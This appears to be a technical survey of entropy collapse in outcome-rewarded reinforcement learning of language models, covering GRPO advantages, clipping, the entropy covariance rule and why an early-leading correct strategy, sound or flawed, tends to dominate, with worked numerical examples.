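# Entropy collapse and the locking in of early successful reasoning strategies in outcome-rewarded training of language models

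## Outcome rewards, advantage and policy entropy

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore lead to different answers, or to the same answer through different steps. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Researchers call the rule that sets the probabilities of those actions a *policy*, and here the policy is the language model.

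Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the main driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In the usual form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs its program against tests, and returns a reward. This is an *outcome reward* because it depends only on that check.

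Models trained with outcome rewards tend to become more accurate and less varied. The loss of variety often happens early and fast, and researchers call it *entropy collapse*. Some of what disappears is error, which is no loss, but good alternatives may disappear too, and the model may settle on whichever strategy happened to earn reward first, whether or not it is sound.

### One GRPO update

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the outcome reward as zero at every token of a response except the last. A response may have thousands of tokens, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them deserved it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Some systems reduce this problem by scoring each reasoning step, but they need a way to judge the steps.

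Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with the problem bluntly. Suppose the prompt asks for 16/64 in lowest terms. The model samples a group of eight responses, and three of them end in 1/4. The checker gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each response, which measures how much better it did than its group:

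$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with $k$ correct responses the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{15}/8$, or about 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. Some systems use a reward of −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, but the advantages are the same because the formula cancels any change of scale.

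Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. The update makes every token in the three correct responses (+1.29) more likely, including those in false steps, and every token in the five wrong responses (−0.77) less likely, including those in good steps.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
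| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lone success on a hard problem gets the largest advantage of any correct response, more than twice what each correct response would get if there were three. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards enlarges advantages when nearly all responses in the group are correct or nearly all are wrong. But Bay and Yearick prove that the update as a whole equals the standard deviation multiplied by a vector pointing from the average wrong response to the average correct one, so for a given difference between the two, an evenly split group changes the model most. Dr. GRPO, a common variant, does not divide by the standard deviation.

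As the last row of the table shows, when all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no learning signal. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens in a group of $G$ responses with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, that probability is under 1% if the model solves the problem half the time and 66% if it solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Some training systems discard such groups and sample replacements.

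When all eight responses in a group are correct, each has zero advantage, so the update doesn't push the model towards a second method if they all used the same one, or towards keeping different methods if they used eight.

### The importance ratio and clipping

Sampling is slow, so many systems make several updates from one batch of responses. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates from them. The first update changes the model, so the remaining responses come from a slightly older version of it, which makes them *off-policy*.

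GRPO handles the mismatch with the *importance ratio*, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model sampled the response. Each token contributes the following term to the quantity that training maximises:

$$\min\left[\, r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A \,\right]$$

where $r$ is the ratio, $A$ the advantage and $\varepsilon$ a limit, commonly 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. A token with a positive advantage gains probability until its ratio passes 1.2, and then its update stops. A token with a negative advantage loses probability until its ratio drops below 0.8. The limit applies only in the direction of the push: if a token from a correct response has slipped to a ratio of 0.7 through the effect of other updates, training still raises it.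 Nor is the limit a wall, since a clipped token can keep drifting as the model learns from other tokens.

*DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. The upper limit therefore cannot fully explain falling entropy under strictly on-policy training. It may still contribute elsewhere because it is proportional. An unlikely token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before its updates stop. *Clip-higher* addresses this by raising only the upper limit.

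The original GRPO objective also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference copy of the model. *DAPO* removed this penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to its original distribution of answers.

### Policy entropy

*Policy entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. At position $t$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

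$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives it after the text so far. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. At 90/10 the figure is 0.33, at 99/1 it is 0.06, and a model that always picks the same token has zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, average this quantity over all the positions in a response and over a batch of training prompts, and that average is what most training systems log.

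Rewarding a token can raise or lower entropy. In the 90/10 choice, raising the likelier token's probability to 99% reduces entropy from 0.33 to 0.06, while raising the other token's to 50% increases it to 0.69. The overall change depends on whether the rewarded tokens were already likely, which Cui and colleagues express as a covariance between probability and advantage. In their runs without countermeasures, entropy fell sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. *DAPO* reports the same fall with ordinary GRPO, and also found that the sampled responses in some groups were nearly identical. The responses in such a group usually all receive the same reward, in which case the group provides no training signal.

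### Pass@k

A second measurement comes from letting the model try more than once. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the standard way to estimate it. For each problem, sample $n$ responses, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, compute

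$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With three correct out of eight, the formula gives 0.375 for one attempt, 0.64 for two and 0.93 for four.

Yue and colleagues made this metric central to the debate about what RLVR does. Their trained models beat the starting models on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. More attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right answer by accident, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 24 of the starting model's 25 solved problems had at least one valid derivation,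 against 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but these samples are too small to support much of a conclusion.

Pass@k is still a poor measure of variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a single problem, pass@k depends only on the chance $P$ that one response is correct, and equals $1-(1-P)^k$. A model that is right 90% of the time and always uses the same method has a higher pass@8 than one that is right 30% of the time and uses five methods.

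### Entropy, strategies and sound reasoning

Papers on entropy collapse often slide from token entropy to "diverse reasoning" and from there to "good reasoning". These can come apart completely.

A *strategy* is a way of reaching an answer that differs from others by more than its wording. Suppose a model's first token selects algebra or trial and error with equal probability, and each of the next 499 tokens is then fully determined. Its average token entropy is 0.0014 nats, which looks like total collapse even though the model still uses both strategies equally often. A model that always does the same algebra but varies between "so" and "hence" at every line would have far higher entropy. *DyJR* (2026) makes the same point about database queries, where token entropy cannot distinguish a different reasoning procedure from a different choice of words.

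Token entropy and answer diversity can also move in opposite directions in real models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, sampled 32 responses per question before and after training. In ProRL, a model trained for unusually long, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO method, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. These results show that token entropy can mislead, but not that the models lost strategies, because answer entropy includes wrong answers and accuracy rose in both models. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports a more direct case, in which the model trained with GRPO had the lowest token entropy but the highest functional diversity of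 the models compared on a question-answering task.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, give an exact account of what a single entropy figure mixes together. If $H(Y)$ is the entropy over complete responses to a prompt and $p$ the chance of a correct one, then

$$H(Y) = h(p) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{correct}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong})$$

where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct at all. The entropy of the correct responses splits further, into valid and invalid reasoning, then into different valid strategies, then into different wordings of one strategy. A falling total is compatible with a fall in any of these. The researchers also compared token entropy in correct and failed responses to the same questions, for six training methods at two model sizes. Failed responses had the higher estimate in all 12 comparisons, and in 10 the confidence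 interval excluded equality. A model that simply fails less often should therefore show some fall in logged entropy without losing a single good strategy. The experiment used one model family and one training run per setting.

A response can reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. In the 16/64 example, suppose that two of the three correct responses divide the numerator and denominator by 16, while the third strikes out the 6 in each number, leaving 1/4. The third response's rule is invalid, since striking out the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *flawed positive*, defined as a response with the correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. The flawed positives it describes are mainly guessed answers and jumps over missing reasoning. Because the checker tests only the final answer, all three responses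 get an advantage of +1.29, which also applies to the digit-striking step.

### The claim as a chain

The fear about early strategies locking in joins four claims:

1. Training reinforces whatever earned reward.
2. As it does so, policy entropy falls.
3. The model stops sampling alternatives, so they can no longer earn reward.
4. The first successful strategy stays, even if its reasoning is flawed.

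The update rule reinforces successful responses, at least for prompts where the group contains both successful and failed responses. As the 90/10 example shows, the rule alone does not guarantee that entropy falls, so evidence for the fall has to come from measurement.

D'Aliberti and colleagues explain the disappearance of alternative strategies with a feedback loop. The checker gives every correct strategy the same reward, so the reward does not protect rare ones. The updates reinforce only what the current model samples. A strategy with a small early lead is sampled and reinforced more often, which increases its lead, while a rare strategy becomes less likely to appear in a group and its expected share of the update shrinks. This loop concerns strategies, and it could run while token entropy stayed high. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a model can remain uncertain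 token by token and still narrow to a few solutions.

The step to flawed strategies seems the weakest, because outcome rewards punish a flaw whenever it changes the answer. A model that simplifies fractions by striking out shared digits will eventually be given 13/39, answer 1/9 and receive a negative advantage. A flaw can survive if it rarely lowers the reward on the training prompts, as with a good guess or a skipped justification, but low entropy may not be the reason it survives. Sound and flawed responses earn the same reward when their answers match, so the reward doesn't favor dropping the flaw even when the model has plenty of entropy left, though such a model is more likely than a collapsed one to sample something else.

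## Theory: why covariance between probability and advantage lowers entropy

Whether a reward raises or lowers entropy depends on how likely the rewarded token already was, as the 90/10 example showed. Cui and colleagues turned this into a formula for the change in entropy at a single update. They adapted its central proof from *How Does RL Policy Entropy Converge During Iteration?*, a 2025 post by Jiacai Liu. Later papers have extended the formula to the sampled tokens that GRPO works with.

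### The covariance rule

A language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, and the text so far (the *state*) is held fixed. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising one token's logit increases its probability and reduces the probabilities of all other tokens by the same proportion.

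Differentiating the entropy $H$ with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\,\big[\log \pi(a) + H\big]$$

Entropy is the average of $-\log \pi(a)$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above the average. If it lies above, raising the logit lowers entropy. If it lies below, raising the logit increases entropy. When all the logits change a little at once, the effects add up:

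$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[\log \pi(a) + H\big]\,\Delta z_a = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

The sum is a covariance because it multiplies each token's deviation from the average log-probability by its change in logit, then averages over the policy. Entropy therefore falls when training raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones.

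This much holds for any small change to a softmax policy, whatever caused it. To bring in rewards, we need to know how the training algorithm moves the logits. *Policy gradient*, the family to which GRPO belongs, moves each logit in the direction that increases expected reward. If $A(a)$ is the advantage of choosing token $a$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, the change is

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\Big[A(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)A(b)\Big] = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

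The last step uses the fact that advantages average to zero over the policy. The factor $\pi(a)$ is there because a token affects the expected reward only as often as the model picks it. Substituting this into the covariance rule gives the first of Cui and colleagues' two theorems:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

*Natural policy gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. For a softmax policy with one parameter per logit, this cancels the factor of probability, so that $\Delta z_a = \eta A(a)$. The second theorem, which Liu derived, follows:

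$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ A(a)\big)$$

Developers rarely use natural gradient on language models because it is slow to compute. Cui and colleagues nevertheless based their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, on the second formula. They argued that common algorithms such as PPO, from which GRPO takes its clipping, also limit how far the probabilities can move.

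### An example with three tokens

Suppose the model chooses between three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.802 nats. If only the first token leads to a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7 (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). The three log-probabilities differ from their average by +0.445, −0.808 and −1.501. The covariance is then

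$$0.7(0.445)(0.3) + 0.2(-0.808)(-0.7) + 0.1(-1.501)(-0.7) \approx 0.31$$

With a natural-gradient step of 0.1, the rule predicts that entropy will fall by 0.031, to 0.771. Recomputing the softmax exactly gives 0.770. The table repeats the calculation for each token in turn, assuming only that token earns reward.

| Token that earns reward | Covariance, natural gradient | Entropy after a natural-gradient step | Covariance, plain gradient |
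| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (0.7) | +0.31 | 0.770 | +0.10 |
| Second (0.2) | −0.16 | 0.818 | −0.07 |
| Third (0.1) | −0.15 | 0.817 | −0.03 |

Rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy, while rewarding the least likely token raises it. Under natural gradient, the decrease is about twice as large as the increase. Under plain gradient, it is about three times as large, because an extra factor of probability makes the updates to rare tokens smaller.

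The sign can also change during training. If the third token keeps earning the reward, its probability reaches about 37% after 17 natural-gradient steps, and entropy peaks at 0.99. After that, the same reward lowers entropy, and the policy eventually chooses the third token almost every time. A rise in entropy may therefore be the start of a collapse onto a different token.

### What one sampled token does

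The covariance formulas need an advantage for every token that the model could have chosen, but GRPO has one only for the tokens it sampled. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived the effect of a single sampled token $k$:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, r A\,\Big[S_k - \sum_i \pi(i)\,S_i\Big], \qquad S_i = \pi(i)\big[\log \pi(i) + H\big]$$

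where $r$ is the importance ratio. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise splits the effect into the advantage and a quantity that depends only on the token and the distribution it came from.

For the three tokens in the example, the bracket is +0.14, −0.33 and −0.32. A single update on a rare token moves entropy more than twice as far as one on the common token, but the model samples rare tokens less often. The three numbers add up to zero when each is weighted by how often its token appears. Wang and colleagues prove that this weighted sum is always zero when the model trains on its own fresh samples. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *STARE* and call it the entropy neutrality identity.

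To first order, entropy drifts downwards only if likelier tokens also tend to have higher advantages. Luo and colleagues attribute entropy collapse to likely tokens being reinforced more often, but by their own identity, the smaller effect of each update on a likely token cancels the higher frequency.

It also follows that many tokens in a response should have no average effect on entropy, even though they all receive the response's advantage. If "so" and "hence" lead to the right answer equally often, updates on them will raise entropy in some batches and lower it in others. Consistent changes in entropy come from positions where the choice of token affects the chance of success.

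### The four cases

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts sampled tokens into four cases by their probability and the sign of their advantage. The paper's names for the cases are in brackets.

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely token | Entropy falls (exploitation) | Entropy rises (error-correction) |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises (exploration) | Entropy falls (suppression) |

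The right-hand column shows the effect of wrong answers. When a high-probability choice leads to a wrong answer, the update moves some of its probability to the alternatives. When an unusual choice leads to a wrong answer, the update reduces its already small probability and moves most of the difference to the most likely choice. This sharpens the policy even though the wrong answer provides no new evidence about the most likely choice.

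Hao and colleagues estimate a sampled token's effect as

$$\Delta H \approx -\frac{\eta}{L}\; I\; r A\; \pi(1-\pi)\,\big[\log \pi + H\big]$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the group and $I$ is 0 if clipping has stopped the token's update and 1 otherwise. They identify four governing factors:

- **Clipping** removes a token's contribution altogether. The upper limit mostly stops unlikely tokens with positive advantage, which would have raised entropy.
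- **Advantage** sets the direction of the update and scales its size, together with the token's probability when the model sampled it, which enters through $r$.
- **The token's current probability** decides, with the next factor, which row of the table applies. A token at nearly 0% or nearly 100% has little effect because $\pi(1-\pi)$ is close to zero.
- **Entropy at that position** sets the line between likely and unlikely, which in this formula is $e^{-H}$.

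Because of the last factor, the probability above which a token counts as likely depends on the current entropy. At an entropy of 0.5 nats this threshold is 61%, so rewarding a token with a probability of 30% raises entropy. At 2 nats the threshold is 14%, so rewarding a token with that same probability lowers entropy.

The proof changes only the logit of the sampled token, whereas a real policy-gradient step also changes the others. Luo and colleagues show that the full update still has a single dividing line, always higher than $e^{-H}$. In the three-token example, it moves from 0.45 to about 0.60. None of the three tokens has a probability between those values, so their classifications don't change, but the simplification will misclassify some moderately likely tokens. The exact cancellation in the neutrality identity also fails under the simplification. Still, it seems to predict the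 direction of entropy change well enough, since entropy moved as predicted when Hao and colleagues strengthened or removed updates in each of the four cases.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

Nothing in the derivation makes the covariance positive. That depends on what the model already knows, and it is easiest to see with whole responses. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, restate the natural-gradient rule with a complete response $y$ as the action in place of a single token, so that $H$ becomes the entropy over complete responses to a prompt. With a reward of 1 or 0 and GRPO's advantages, the covariance in a large group simplifies to

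$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y),\, A\big) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big(\overline{\log \pi}_{\text{correct}} - \overline{\log \pi}_{\text{wrong}}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the share of correct responses and the bars are averages over correct and wrong responses. The square root is the standard deviation of the rewards, which Bay and Yearick found scaling the GRPO update as a whole. The covariance is positive whenever correct responses are, on average, more probable than wrong ones.

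Pretrained models usually meet this condition. Cui and colleagues attribute the high covariance early in training to well-calibrated confidence, meaning that the answers a model favors are more often right. Wang and colleagues likewise describe models as getting correct answers mostly from "safe" responses of high probability, while exploratory ones are more likely to fail. The fall in entropy therefore starts from a desirable property, the link between the model's confidence and its correctness. A model whose confidence was unrelated to correctness would have a covariance near zero. One that was confidently wrong would have a negative covariance, so training would increase its entropy, at least until the correct responses became the likely ones.

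Cui and colleagues also found that the covariance was higher on easier prompts, where the model's preferences are a better guide to what will succeed. In the simplified formula, the square root is 0.3 whether the model solves a prompt 10% or 90% of the time, so it cannot explain a difference between those two prompts, but the gap in log-probability can. However, they measured the plain-gradient form, which has an extra factor of probability. That factor gives more weight to prompts on which the model's responses are already likely, so it may account for some of the difference.

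However, once the model solves a prompt every time, the square root is zero, and so is the effect on entropy. The effect should be strongest on prompts that the model solves fairly often but not always, and on which its wrong answers are clearly less probable than its right ones.

### The entropy-flow account

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the four cases as two opposing flows. They estimate each sampled token's effect on entropy, then separately add up the increases and decreases in a batch. In ordinary GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the decreases outweighed the increases, by a wide margin for the first 50 steps.

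This adds to the covariance rule mainly by showing where a remedy might act, since one can enlarge one flow or reduce the other. They also found that entropy collapsed in much the same way under GRPO with eight updates per batch and under a strictly on-policy version, where clipping is inactive, which is consistent with the covariance itself being the cause.

The sizes of the flows are less certain than their direction. Xu and colleagues take their estimate from Hao and colleagues but weight each token by $(1-\pi)^2$, whereas the earlier formula reduces to a weight of $(1-\pi)$ for on-policy training. Both weights are positive, so the choice between them doesn't change which flow a token belongs to, but it can change the balance between the flows. The logged entropy fell sharply over the same steps, which makes the negative sign believable.

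Luo and colleagues argue that the imbalance is small compared with the flows. Under their assumptions, the net flow as a share of the total flow is inversely proportional to response length. If that is right, slightly increasing the weight of rare, successful tokens would be enough to make entropy rise instead of fall. They also describe a feedback loop in which falling entropy makes rare tokens rarer in the next batch, which weakens the upward flow and lets entropy fall further.

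But the downward flow also weakens as one token comes to dominate. For a choice between two tokens where only the likelier one earns reward, the natural-gradient covariance is $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is now that token's probability. This is 0.22 at 80/20, 0.20 at 90/10 and only 0.05 at 99/1. So the loop need not keep speeding up, and the rule predicts that entropy falls steeply while the model still spreads probability over several tokens, then approaches zero slowly. Xu and colleagues' net flow likewise shrank towards zero as entropy levelled off.

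### Assumptions and limits

The theorems assume a *tabular* policy, in which each combination of state and token has its own logit that training can adjust separately. In a language model, all the logits come from the same network weights, so an update that makes "let x be" more likely on one problem may make it more likely on thousands of others. The formulas don't account for this. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives the same kind of result for tabular policies, notes that transformers involve a much more complex gradient term. Wang and colleagues call a rigorous treatment an open challenge. They argue that the separate effects of single tokens dominate when learning rates are small, and support this with training runs in which entropy moved as the simple theory predicts.

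The rule is also a first-order approximation, accurate only for small steps. Wang and colleagues justify it by the small learning rate, around one millionth, but that rate applies to the network's weights. Each logit depends on billions of weights, so logits can move much further. A token whose probability has risen to the usual clipping limit, a factor of 1.2, has gained 0.18 in log-probability. The approximation seems to stay accurate for changes of roughly this size, since its error in the three-token example was below 0.001 nats.

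The first-order approximation also fails when two options are equally likely. At 50/50 every log-probability equals the average, so the covariance and the predicted change in entropy are both zero, whichever token earns reward. But a step of 0.1 moves the policy to 52.5/47.5 and lowers entropy slightly, from 0.6931 to 0.6919. After that the covariance is positive and the rule applies normally. The first-order theory therefore cannot explain the first small lead.

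The derivation makes two more simplifications. It assumes plain gradient steps, whereas real systems usually use Adam, which rescales the update for each weight, and often make several updates per batch. It also assumes that the mix of positions at which the model chooses tokens stays fixed. If responses come to contain more routine arithmetic, the logged average entropy can fall without any change in the model's uncertainty at a given position.

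The covariance in the theorem also differs from the one Cui and colleagues use to pick out tokens in their remedies. The theorem's covariance is calculated over alternative tokens at one position, while their practical estimate is calculated over tokens from the whole batch. The estimate can therefore be positive merely because correct responses contain more easy, high-probability positions than wrong ones. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between this estimate and the true entropy change of individual tokens, compared with a correlation of about 0.4 for their own estimate.

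Even a perfect version of the rule would not account for what the tokens mean, because entropy and covariance depend only on the tokens' probabilities and advantages. Suppose the token with probability 0.7 begins the valid simplification of 16/64, dividing both numbers by 16, and is the only one that leads to the right answer. Entropy falls to 0.770. It falls to the same value if that token instead begins the invalid digit-striking method. If digit-striking starts at probability 0.1 and is the only method to earn reward, entropy rises to 0.817 while the model becomes more likely to use the invalid method.

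## Theory: why an early lead among correct strategies grows

The covariance rule predicts how fast a model loses entropy, but not which of several correct strategies it ends up using. The reward doesn't determine this either. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* proves that any policy producing only correct responses maximizes the RLVR objective, whether it uses one strategy, all of them equally or any other mixture. Plain policy gradient still changes the relative shares of equally rewarded strategies, through the feedback loop that favors an early leader.

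### The log-ratio equation

Treat each strategy as a single action with its own logit. A plain policy-gradient step then changes the logit of strategy $i$ in proportion to $p_i a_i$, where $p_i$ is the strategy's share of responses and $a_i$ its advantage (again leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). The logarithm of the ratio between two shares equals the difference between their logits. From this, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, obtain

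$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $t$ is training time, the number of small updates multiplied by the learning rate. If the two strategies earn the same reward, they have the same advantage $a$, and the right-hand side becomes $a(p_i - p_j)$. This advantage is positive as long as the model sometimes fails, so the more common strategy grows relative to the less common one.

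Suppose a model uses a flawed strategy in 40% of its responses and a sound one in 30%, and fails in the other 30%. On the training prompts the flaw never changes the final answer, so both strategies receive a reward of 1, while failures receive 0. The average reward is 0.70, and the advantages are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.7. Multiplying each advantage by its share of responses gives logit changes of 0.12, 0.09 and −0.21 times the learning rate. Both strategies become more likely, but the flawed one gains faster. If the sound strategy had started at 40% and the flawed one at 30%, the sound one would have gained faster.

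*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* reaches the same result by counting samples. In a group of $K$ responses, a strategy with share $p$ appears $Kp$ times on average, and each appearance raises its logit by the same amount. The expected change in the log-ratio of strategies $i$ and $j$ is therefore $\eta K A^{+}(p_i - p_j)$, where $A^{+}$ is the advantage of a correct response. In the appendix to their paper on ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with several distinct solutions, D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that Dr. GRPO and another variant, MaxRL, push the shares on a given prompt in the same average direction and differ only in speed. Bay and Yearick's identity for the GRPO update implies the same for GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation changes how quickly a lead grows but not the path that the shares follow.

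*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) models the policy as a mixture of fixed behaviors, where training changes only their weights. The paper proves that among the behaviors with the highest expected reward, any initial lead keeps growing. The proof tracks $v_i = e^{-z_i}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of behavior $i$. If behavior $i$ leads an equally rewarded behavior $j$, the difference $v_j - v_i$ stays constant while both values shrink, so the ratio $v_j / v_i$ rises.

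If one successful behavior starts strictly ahead of the other successful ones, its probability approaches 1 in this model. The changes $p_i a_i$ add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant. As the logits of the failing behaviors fall without limit, those of the successful ones must rise to compensate. Because the gap between the $v$ values is constant, only the leader's logit can rise without limit. D'Aliberti and colleagues state the same winner-takes-all limit.

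The table follows the example as failures become rarer. The last column anticipates natural gradient, under which the ratio stays at 4:3.

| Share of failures | Plain gradient: flawed / sound | Natural gradient: flawed / sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (start) | 40% / 30% | 40% / 30% |
| 10% | 55% / 35% | 51% / 39% |
| 1% | 71% / 28% | 57% / 42% |
| 0.1% | 85% / 15% | 57% / 43% |

Under the plain gradient, failures fall to 10% at $t = 6.4$, to 1% at about 67 and to 0.1% at about 600, so most of the gain in accuracy comes early. Much of the concentration happens late, though it happens sooner when the initial lead is bigger. For example, starting from 60% and 10%, the two strategies are at 82% and 8% by the time failures have dropped to 10%.

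In this model, the lead never stops growing, but it grows ever more slowly. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes the divergence as accelerating because a wider gap strengthens the push, but the push also depends on the advantage, which shrinks as failures disappear. In the example, the log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.030 at first, 0.020 when failures fall to 10% and 0.004 when they fall to 1%.

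### The assumption that produces a winner

Sinha and colleagues' claim that maximizing expected reward leads to collapse under any optimization algorithm is too strong. An exact natural-gradient step changes the logits in the example by +0.3, +0.3 and −0.7 times the learning rate. The logits of the two correct strategies rise equally, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 4:3. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that these dynamics are the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which equally fit types keep their relative numbers.

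One correct strategy therefore comes to dominate because the plain gradient's logit update contains the factor $p_i$, which the natural gradient cancels. The objective doesn't specify how to divide probability among correct strategies, so the division depends on the update rule.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also preserve the ratio between correct strategies. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the exact solution to the GRPO objective with such a penalty and without clipping. For a given prompt, the solution multiplies the starting probability of every correct response by the same factor, so two correct strategies that start at a ratio of 4:3 stay at that ratio. This assumes that each round of training finds the best of all possible policies, whereas real training takes a few gradient steps per round.

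Which strategy wins also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose each complete response has its own logit, and the model spreads the flawed strategy's 40% evenly over 40 wordings and the sound strategy's 30% evenly over three. Each flawed wording has a share of 1%, and its logit rises by 0.003. Each sound wording has a share of 10%, and its logit rises by 0.03. The sound strategy's total share now grows relative to the flawed strategy's, even though it started smaller.

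A policy that chooses step by step can behave differently. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO with an entropy bonus to train one on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy reached both destinations early in training, but by the end nearly every sample went to the one with more paths. A strategy may thus win because there are more ways to carry it out, whether or not it is sound.

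Like the covariance rule, the analysis by d'Aliberti and colleagues leaves out shared weights, finite step sizes and the workings of the optimizer. It also leaves out clipping, and it's unclear whether plain or natural gradient better approximates GRPO. The equation describes a plausible mechanism, but it can't predict from the starting shares alone which strategy a real model will settle on or how soon.

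Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the share of the outcome that earned it, which removes the factor of probability. In the 40/30/30 example, the logit changes become 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6, so the sound strategy catches up with the flawed one and each ends at 50%. This would preserve variety, but also the flawed strategy.

### Sampling noise and early commitment in bandits

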